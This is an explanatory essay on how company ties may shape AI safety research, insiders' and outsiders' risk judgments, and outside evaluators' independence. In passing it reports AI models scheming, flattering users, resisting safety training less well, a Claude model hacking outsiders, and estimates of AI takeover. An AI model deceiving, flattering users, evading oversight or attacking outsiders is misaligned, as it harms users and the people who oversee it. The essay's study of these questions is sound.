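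*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They found most of them by searching OpenAlex, a public research database, for terms such as "language model". They added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites because OpenAlex leaves it out.

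Strauss and colleagues roughly halved the collection by searching for words such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment". They then used an OpenAI model to narrow it to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and to sort those into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. They divided each paper among institutions in proportion to its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

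Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, about one in six compared with one in eight on the adjusted counts. But company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. University researchers did far more work on ethics and bias, such as errors that mainly affect people of one race or income group. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found a similar division in a related field. Of 95 studies, 82 had only academic authors and the other 13 had authors from both universities and companies.

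The strongest criticism in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* is that companies "severely neglect" harms from products already in use. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so the table also gives a rate per 1,000 papers, calculated from the published counts.

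| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Persuasion, addiction and sycophancy | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
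| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |

Relative to their output, companies published about a third as much as universities on misinformation and 40% as much on medicine, but twice as much on false statements and coding errors. Neither group published much on persuasion or sycophancy, and none of the papers covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. It is therefore fair to say that companies "severely neglect" some areas, but universities neglected several of them almost as much.

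Even the gap in medicine is uncertain. The word search picks up any paper that mentions a hospital, including papers on how AI could help doctors. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. Stanford and the University of Washington also have medical schools, so one would expect universities to publish more about medicine regardless of who funded the research.

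Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models. These often contain tests for persuasion or false statements, so the count omits some of what companies disclose about these risks. The count ends in March 2025, and the balance may have changed since.

In the abstract of the April 2025 version, Strauss and colleagues wrote that attention to problems such as bias had waned "as commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns have taken precedence". They dropped this explanation from the May abstract, which was sensible because a count of papers can't reveal motives. The two proposed causes also have different implications, because if company researchers study alignment out of fear of human extinction, a university researcher with the same fear might choose the same topic without any company tie. Strauss and colleagues have a point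 of view too, since their study comes from a project that philanthropies fund to address harms from AI's "unrestrained commercialization".

### Who gets cited

Companies could also influence which topics academics choose, if academics follow their lead. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) examined funding rather than authors' employers. They searched for funders' names in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, focusing on 2018 to 2022. One person checked the names that appeared often, which produced a list of 216 companies, and a program compared the remaining names with that list. They counted any company that funded a paper as "Big Tech".

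By this measure, companies funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures are probably too low, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding and may not mention free access to models or computing power. The method also apparently counts a paper by company employees, such as those at Google DeepMind, as unfunded if they acknowledge no funder, even though the company paid their salaries.

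In the study by Gnewuch and colleagues, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers without acknowledged funding. This gap is large, but the study's better-known figures exaggerate it. By those figures, 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other two groups.

Each percentage is a group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. The company-funded group had an h-index of 570 and 4,801 papers, which gives 12%. This calculation favours small groups. If every paper has 50 citations, a group of 100 papers and a group of 1,000 papers both have an h-index of 50, but the smaller group gets 50% and the larger one 5%.

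The evidence that company-funded research mostly cites itself is even weaker. Company-funded papers made up a share of the citations in other company-funded papers that was about 2 percentage points above the average across the three funding groups. Papers with public or nonprofit funding and papers with no funding favoured their own groups even more.

Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with references averaging 4.8 years old, compared with about 5 years for unfunded papers. They drew on a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 72% for unfunded papers.

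The study reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and concludes from it that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. Squaring the correlation, which is the usual method, gives less than 2%.

None of these measures shows that a company-funded paper reached a biased conclusion. Citations measure attention, which a paper can attract for good reasons. Researchers often cite Meta's paper on PyTorch, for example, because they use the software it introduced. A count of topics shows which questions researchers asked, but not how they answered them. If a company published 50 papers on misinformation that all wrongly found no problem, its research would still look balanced in the table above. To detect biased conclusions, someone would have to compare answers to the same question from researchers with different funders, as Oostrom did with antidepressants.

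### How much company research concerns safety?

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measured the balance between safety and other research within three companies. Finke collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications list, and used a Google model to estimate from each title whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then fitted a trend for each company, with 90% confidence intervals.

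The share of posts in the safety category rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. But the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the data don't support a reliable ranking. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so moving one post into or out of the safety category would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points.

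The confidence intervals account for small samples, but not for differences in what the companies publish. A blog post is something a company chose to publish for a wide audience, while Google DeepMind's list consists of papers. Finke thinks the list is a better guide to how researchers spend their time. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini chatbot models, as one commenter pointed out, and this lowers its safety share.

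Another commenter noted that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website for alignment research, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed and said a second version would probably be needed. Until someone adds those posts, Anthropic's apparent decline is weak evidence that its priorities have changed.

Companies also rarely publish research on how to make their best models more capable, so their publications can overstate how much of their work is on safety. Suppose a company has 100 projects, 20 of them on safety, and publishes 10 of the safety projects and 10 of the others. Half of its publications would be on safety, although only a fifth of its projects are. If it later published 30 of the other projects instead of 10, the safety share of its publications would fall to a quarter, even if it cancelled no safety work.

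### The comparison with tobacco

Concern about company influence on AI research is older than ChatGPT. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. From 1954, tobacco companies funded health research through a council with distinguished scientific advisers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the effects of smoking, and the people who chose what to fund, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They also looked for research that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds.

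Abdalla and Abdalla argued that technology companies, like tobacco companies before them, began to fund work on AI ethics as public opinion turned against them. They did not claim that the companies set out to manipulate academics. Documents released through lawsuits had revealed the tobacco industry's intentions, but there were no comparable documents for technology companies.

One study examined the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%). It rose to 32 of 33 when the count included funding during graduate study and any past job at such a company, even an internship.

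Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine the funding of another 16 professors who had published on AI ethics, so the share with company funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The share was also 58% among all the professors who worked on AI (48 of 83), so there is no sign that companies favoured those who wrote about ethics. The broad definition of a tie, which produced the figure of 32 out of 33, would also include Mohamed Abdalla, who had interned at Google.

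The pair also found that 10 of 17 articles on AI's social impact in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a financial tie to one of these companies. Gnewuch and colleagues later described this as 59% of such papers in top AI journals, which suggests a much larger survey.

Later research confirmed that company ties are common. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on how computers process language and found that 28% had at least one author from a company. In 2024, the share exceeded a third. Fewer than 3% had only company authors, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with academics.

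Most researchers have no known company ties, at least in social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties behind half of the papers but for only 21% of the authors, because a small group of well-connected researchers appeared on many papers. They also found that company ties were rarer in work on platform dynamics, which fits the tobacco comparison. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) summarises studies that fit it too, which found that AI research involving companies concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods. Neither result shows that a company caused the pattern.

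Leaks provide the closest equivalent to the tobacco documents. Abdalla and Abdalla cite documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". In their 2025 perspective, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe papers that four Meta employees gave to the US Congress. The employees alleged that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual-reality devices. Meta said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the allegation about the lawyers is true, it is direct evidence that an employer kept its researchers away from a risk. However, it concerns virtual reality and doesn't show how often this happens in AI-risk research.

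### Innocent explanations

Access may explain why company staff write more about alignment, since only a company can change how it trains its most advanced models. But it is a poor explanation for the lack of research on products in use, because companies have the records of how people use their chatbots and outsiders mostly don't. If access determined the topics, companies would have published more than universities on persuasion and misinformation, but they published less.

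Privacy may partly explain this, since people tell chatbots sensitive things. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic built a tool, Clio, that studies Claude users' conversations while protecting their privacy.

Researchers also choose employers who share their interests. Carlsmith had worked on catastrophic risk for years before he joined Anthropic. Many of the researchers interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) said their type of research had not fundamentally changed when they left academia for industry, although those at start-ups said their goals had become more applied. These interviews predate today's AI boom, and people are not always good judges of what has influenced them.

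*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) tracked the careers of about 60,000 AI researchers. Those who moved from universities to companies already had more citations than their colleagues, and researchers who used deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, were more likely to move. A simple comparison of company and university papers therefore mixes the effects of working at a company with differences that existed before the researchers moved.

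Shared interests are a less innocent explanation if people develop them to get hired. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) suggests that both established researchers and recent graduates may do this.

Commercial secrecy may also explain some gaps. A company that learns what keeps people talking to its chatbot has good reason to hide this from competitors, even if the finding is flattering. The research might therefore exist without outsiders knowing about it.

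Companies published a lot of research on false statements, even though these embarrass any company that sells a chatbot. Commercial usefulness seems to explain this better than secrecy or fear of embarrassment, which would both discourage publication. Customers want a model that makes fewer mistakes, so research on mistakes helps sell the product. Research showing that a chatbot is too persuasive or too pleasant to stop using might hurt sales. This difference could steer a company's research even if no manager ever tried to suppress a topic.

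### How to test for pressure

Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each researcher who moved to a company with a similar one who stayed at a university, and compared the two before and after the move. The movers rose by about 5 percentile points in the citation rankings relative to their matches, but the advantage faded over roughly ten years. The study did not measure whether the movers changed topics, but the same method would suit that question. Jurowetzki and colleagues proposed using it to compare the content of researchers' papers, and Bosten and Kleinberg later suggested a similar study and published data that could help.

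The best way to test whether company ties change which AI risks researchers study would be to compare people who joined a frontier company with people who turned down an offer from the same company. The company wanted to hire both groups, so they probably had similar skills and interests. Readers who did not know where the authors worked would label each paper by topic and by whose products it concerned. If a researcher stopped writing about harms from the new employer's products but kept writing about the same harms from competitors' products, a general change of interests would be unlikely to explain the difference.

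Secrecy could still produce that result, since employees can't freely publish what they know about their own company's products. To rule it out, the study would need the company's internal records of proposals, approvals and results. An outside auditor could examine these in confidence and publish only the totals. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Papers on harms from the employer's products after joining | Internal records |
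|---|---|---|
| Shared interests | About as many as before | Few proposals from people who had never studied these harms |
| Access | More, because the researcher can now use internal data | Many proposals, which managers usually approve |
| Secrecy | Fewer | Projects go ahead, but flattering and unflattering results both stay internal |
| Pressure | Fewer | Managers reject proposals or mainly hold back unflattering results |

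The records would miss projects that staff never proposed because they expected a refusal, so the auditor would also have to ask them about these in confidence. The sample would also be small, so the study could detect only a large effect. Glass.ai counted only 373 safety staff at four frontier companies, while Jurowetzki and colleagues had 4,751 movers from across AI.

Another test, which doesn't depend on people changing jobs, is to compare a company's research before and after it introduces a new product. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, it gained a financial reason to avoid research on how chatbots persuade people. Its researchers' interests and access presumably stayed much the same that month. An auditor could compare the number of persuasion projects the same researchers proposed, and the number their managers approved, in the year before and the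 year after, then do the same for staff at a company that sells no advertising. A drop at OpenAI alone would be hard to explain without the advertising business.

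## Do researchers inside companies judge the danger differently?

Counting papers can show which risks company researchers study, but not how dangerous they think AI is. People who suspect that employers influence this judgment disagree about the direction. Some expect company staff to understate the danger, because alarm can lead to regulation, lawsuits and delays. Others expect staff to exaggerate it, because a technology that could end civilisation sounds powerful enough to invest in, and because a large company can cope with strict rules more easily than a small competitor.

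### Two opposing accusations

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Albergotti (2025) reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. He had spent years weighing companies' claims about themselves, and he thought Clark and Dario Amodei were sincere.

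Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a related criticism that could hold even if the fear is sincere. She argues that talk of human extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as military AI that helps kill people. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times in September, includes her comments. It also notes that both companies were seeking investors for their stock market listings and trying to gain political influence before the US midterm elections. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

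Jacob Coxon made the opposite accusation when he resigned from Anthropic that month, writing that senior people express more fear in private than in the press. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for playing down the danger after Claude hacked outsiders. The company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it later walked this back.

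Both accusations could be true of the same company, which could exaggerate the general danger of AI while understating the danger of its own product. Anthropic, for example, benefits if people believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful, and also if they believe that this year's Claude is safe to use.

One way to tell whether staff exaggerate or understate the danger is to compare their public and private estimates of it. Staff who exaggerate to help the business should give lower estimates in private, while those who play the danger down should give higher ones. Coxon's account supports the view that staff play it down, but it comes from one person who had just quit in protest.

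### What surveys and interviews show

No survey appears to compare safety staff at frontier companies with AI-risk researchers elsewhere. The closest comparison covers AI researchers in general. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview in August and September 2025, and 25 (14%) accepted. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, and nine were at universities. The others worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

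The interviews were about AI that automates AI research. Such systems could build better successors, which could do the same in turn, a process called recursive self-improvement. Twenty of the 25 people interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, so the concern extended beyond company staff.

The researchers disagreed about how easily research could be automated. Most of those at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path from today's coding tools to automated research. University researchers more often expected large obstacles that only new ideas could overcome, and most of the few researchers with little concern worked at universities. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company scientist expected gradual, visible change.

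The interviewees had several explanations for the divide. A former company researcher said that people inside had repeatedly seen arguments about AI's limits proved wrong. Others said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies. Sceptics pointed out that the companies answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

Academics face pressures of their own. A doctoral student said that an academic who raises these scenarios risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. A company researcher thought that academics who discussed the subject could lose funding. If they are right, part of the gap exists because some academics understate their concern.

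Field and colleagues kept the interviewees anonymous, so company scientists had little to gain by promoting their employers' products. Company staff still took runaway progress seriously, which makes it less likely that their public warnings are only marketing. But even in anonymous interviews, people may express sincere beliefs that their colleagues and incentives have shaped over the years.

The sample is also very small. The company group has only seven people, so each one accounts for 14 percentage points. Field and colleagues found ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from MATS. They used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to sort the interviewees' positions into categories. They list everyone at a frontier company as a research scientist, so a reader can't tell whether the safety staff among them thought differently. Academics may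 also have become less sceptical since 2025, given how fast AI has advanced.

The research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in 2023, of 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. The results combine answers from researchers at companies and universities, so they can't show whether the two groups differ.

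*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered an almost identical question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. Slightly different wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably arose because worried people chose to attend. A comparison between Anthropic's safety teams and a university computer science department would have the same problem.

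Researchers' knowledge of AI safety may also affect how they judge the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Company safety staff have to know these ideas for their jobs, so they could be more worried than other AI researchers even if their pay had no influence on them. But people may also read about AI safety because they are already worried.

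Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic have published their views, though two people are too few to represent researchers inside companies. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, as Fortune (2026) reported. That is at least twice the median in the AI Impacts survey, although the survey question had no deadline and also covered outcomes that people survive. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote at the same time that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

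### Staff who asked for a way to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), a much larger group of company employees publicly asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun human control, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

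An early version of the statement had 1,171 signatories. The statement had 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

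The statement's signatories held differing views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the statement's website that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". But Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, hoped the tools would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing them voluntarily before the government got involved.

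The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the letter's organisers for not spelling out the full threat to human survival, because people could then sign without accepting a particular view of the danger. Readers therefore can't tell from a signature whether someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

The statement is also weak evidence of dissent, because the signatories asked for something their employers already supported. Anthropic had said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI work. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently called for an international watchdog, as Bloomberg's Metz and Ghaffary noted in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement.

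The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the first evening with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. The table adds each company's response.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Supported the statement, and its chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Agreed that the world may need to pace AI, and offered to help |
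| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Said it was committed to developing AI safely |

The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, the company that supported the statement most strongly. This could mean that employees follow their leaders, or that worried people choose to work there. The shares also include salespeople and other staff who may never have considered signing, so they are weak evidence about researchers in particular.

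The signatures still show that many people inside the companies are willing to say publicly that their work could get out of control. To measure dissent, one would need a statement that the employer opposed, or an anonymous staff survey that included a question on whether their company should slow down even if its competitors did not.

The signatories and their opponents may disagree mostly about what will happen. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi argues that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want, but that they also want to prevent a far more extreme acceleration that their opponents don't expect. Field and colleagues interviewed company and university researchers, who disagreed about much the same forecast.

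The signatures on an older statement are another hint that whether people sign depends on where they work. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* reported that executives from OpenAI and DeepMind had signed it, but Time noted that no Meta employees had. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about advanced AI while building it. By July 2026 Meta had a different chief scientist, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Meta's staff and the evidence about AI had both changed in those three years, so the company's influence is only one possible explanation for who signed.

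### Outsiders who called Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the signed MisAnthropic Statement. The statement accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accused the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its interests. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the statement concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company."

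At least 80 people signed at first, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. Six days later, more than 1,000 had signed, according to the organisers' newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* details the accusations. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that the company tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic presented as a competitive advantage a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, a process it had warned the public about.

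Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, and no later reply appears to have become public. It had answered similar criticism before. After Coxon resigned in September, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. The company also pointed to its scaling policy, which the critics say it weakened. In October Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

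The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement share a low opinion of how Anthropic behaves, but they disagree about the danger of AI, so the statement doesn't show that outsiders see more danger than insiders do. Tegmark thinks that uncontrolled AI could cause human extinction, while Guillaume Verdon, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), is a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to advance quickly. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

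Some insiders agree with much of the critics' case. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning AI far smarter than people, a criticism Tegmark could have made. Tegmark concludes that people should think twice before investing in Anthropic, whereas Hubinger continues to work there. These two, at least, disagree mainly over whether a careful company makes things better by taking part in the race. An employee has more to lose on this question, since someone who decides that the company should not exist will find it hard to stay.

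### When insiders and outsiders assess the same model

Estimates of extinction risk are hard to check, but outsiders can sometimes check what a company concludes about a particular model. In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The nonprofit METR reviewed this argument, using some material that Anthropic had not published.

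METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that a model could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, before it could do all of the research itself.

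METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. If METR had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the published report and wrote a second review to reflect those changes. It also recommended larger and more detailed surveys. The outside reviewers therefore improved the argument but did not change its conclusion. The same seems to have happened later in the year, when METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

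Anthropic's staff had therefore reached the same conclusion as outsiders but overstated the evidence for it. This could be a sign of motivated reasoning, or staff who used the model every day may have been sure of its limits and seen little need to prove them. If a negative answer in the survey meant that the model could not do the work, the counting error made the model look safer, but one answer is too little to show bias. The case would have been more revealing if the outsiders had found a serious danger, because Anthropic would then have had to choose between its own judgment and theirs.

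Access to a company's data may also make outsiders more alarmed. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), they reached a conclusion similar to his, apparently that AI research may soon accelerate, but could not publish their results. If so, at least part of the gap between companies and universities comes from what company staff can see. But nobody else can check the unpublished findings.

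OpenAI and Anthropic have also run their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to be aligned as well as its own models or better. That finding is more credible because each company had a commercial reason to make the other look bad.

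The companies criticised each other too. Anthropic saw worrying behaviour in two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when people tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less good at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training. The Claude models' results ranged from especially good to especially poor across tests of scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals. Anthropic also concluded that both companies' models had some tendency to flatter users.

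This exchange is weaker evidence than METR's review about whether insiders and outsiders judge danger differently. The testers had not made the models they tested, but they still worked in the industry. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its products, which may have encouraged politeness. Each used its own tests, so a difference between two results could come from the test instead of the tester. Both companies said that their newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had improved, but each was judging its own product. For a fairer comparison, both companies could run the same tests on the same models and write down their conclusions before seeing each other's.

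### Did people who changed employers change their minds?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google. Later that month he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He had become more worried while still at Google, as AI models improved faster than he had expected, so leaving seems mainly to have made him feel freer to speak about a concern he already had.

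Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. From 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026 and also sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, but he is not an employee.

In the same month, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He said in the same lecture that the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He expects companies to be more careful than that and hopes the real probability is much lower, so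 this is consistent with his 15% estimate.

One of his estimates did change. In September he put the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating at 50%, and by November at about two thirds, with low confidence. He cited AI's progress in mathematics in October, which he considered greater than in the previous decade. His new job at OpenAI evidently didn't make him play down the danger. He also thinks that AI developers should probably slow down now, which would be expensive for OpenAI. That is some evidence against the idea that his warnings serve the company.

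Christiano's board position may still affect what he says about OpenAI. When he spoke to journalists in October, he discussed AI safety in general and not the decisions of particular companies, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Board members have ordinary duties of confidentiality, so this doesn't show that he held back a criticism. But his audience learned much more about how dangerous he thinks AI is than about whether he thinks OpenAI is handling it well.

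Joe Carlsmith's case may become a better test, because he published his estimate of the danger and his opinion of Anthropic just before he started working there. Anyone can compare that post with what he writes after several years at the company, although new evidence about AI could also change his views. The post wasn't entirely independent of his employers, because he showed it to communications staff at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before publishing it.

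## Can outside evaluators be independent of the companies they examine?

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report relied partly on material that Anthropic had chosen to share. External evaluators, organisations outside an AI company that assess its models or safety practices, usually need the company's permission to do this work. The company decides whether they get access, what they see and how long their access lasts, and it can choose another evaluator next time if they publish something damaging.

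An evaluator could avoid this by testing only models already on sale, but by then the public is using them, and their safeguards may hide what they can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access lets them see some of what happens inside it, and white-box access lets them examine everything inside it and retrain it for their tests.

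Most evaluators get black-box access, little technical information and only days to test a model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main danger is that the tests miss a dangerous ability the model has. An evaluator that is completely free to publish can therefore still reassure the public by mistake.

METR's early work shows how weak an evaluator's position can be. It tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. The team that tested GPT-4 never saw the final version and could not retrain the model. METR later said nobody should think of this work as an audit.

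### How three evaluators earn their money

METR is a charity in Berkeley, so it has no shareholders. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's nonprofit, and separated from it in December 2023. In 2024 it received about $13.6 million in contributions. That October it announced roughly $17 million through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative linked to the TED conferences (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

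A year later, METR was looking for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. That is more than five times the contributions it received in all of 2024. However, donors often spread a commitment over several years, so METR's yearly budget may have grown much less.

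METR needs the money largely because it recruits the same people as the companies it assesses. Few people outside those companies can follow their safety arguments, which depend on details of how they trained a model. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, but as a charity it has no shares to offer.

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally charges companies a fair market price because it believes evaluation should become an established industry like others. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on that company's evaluation.

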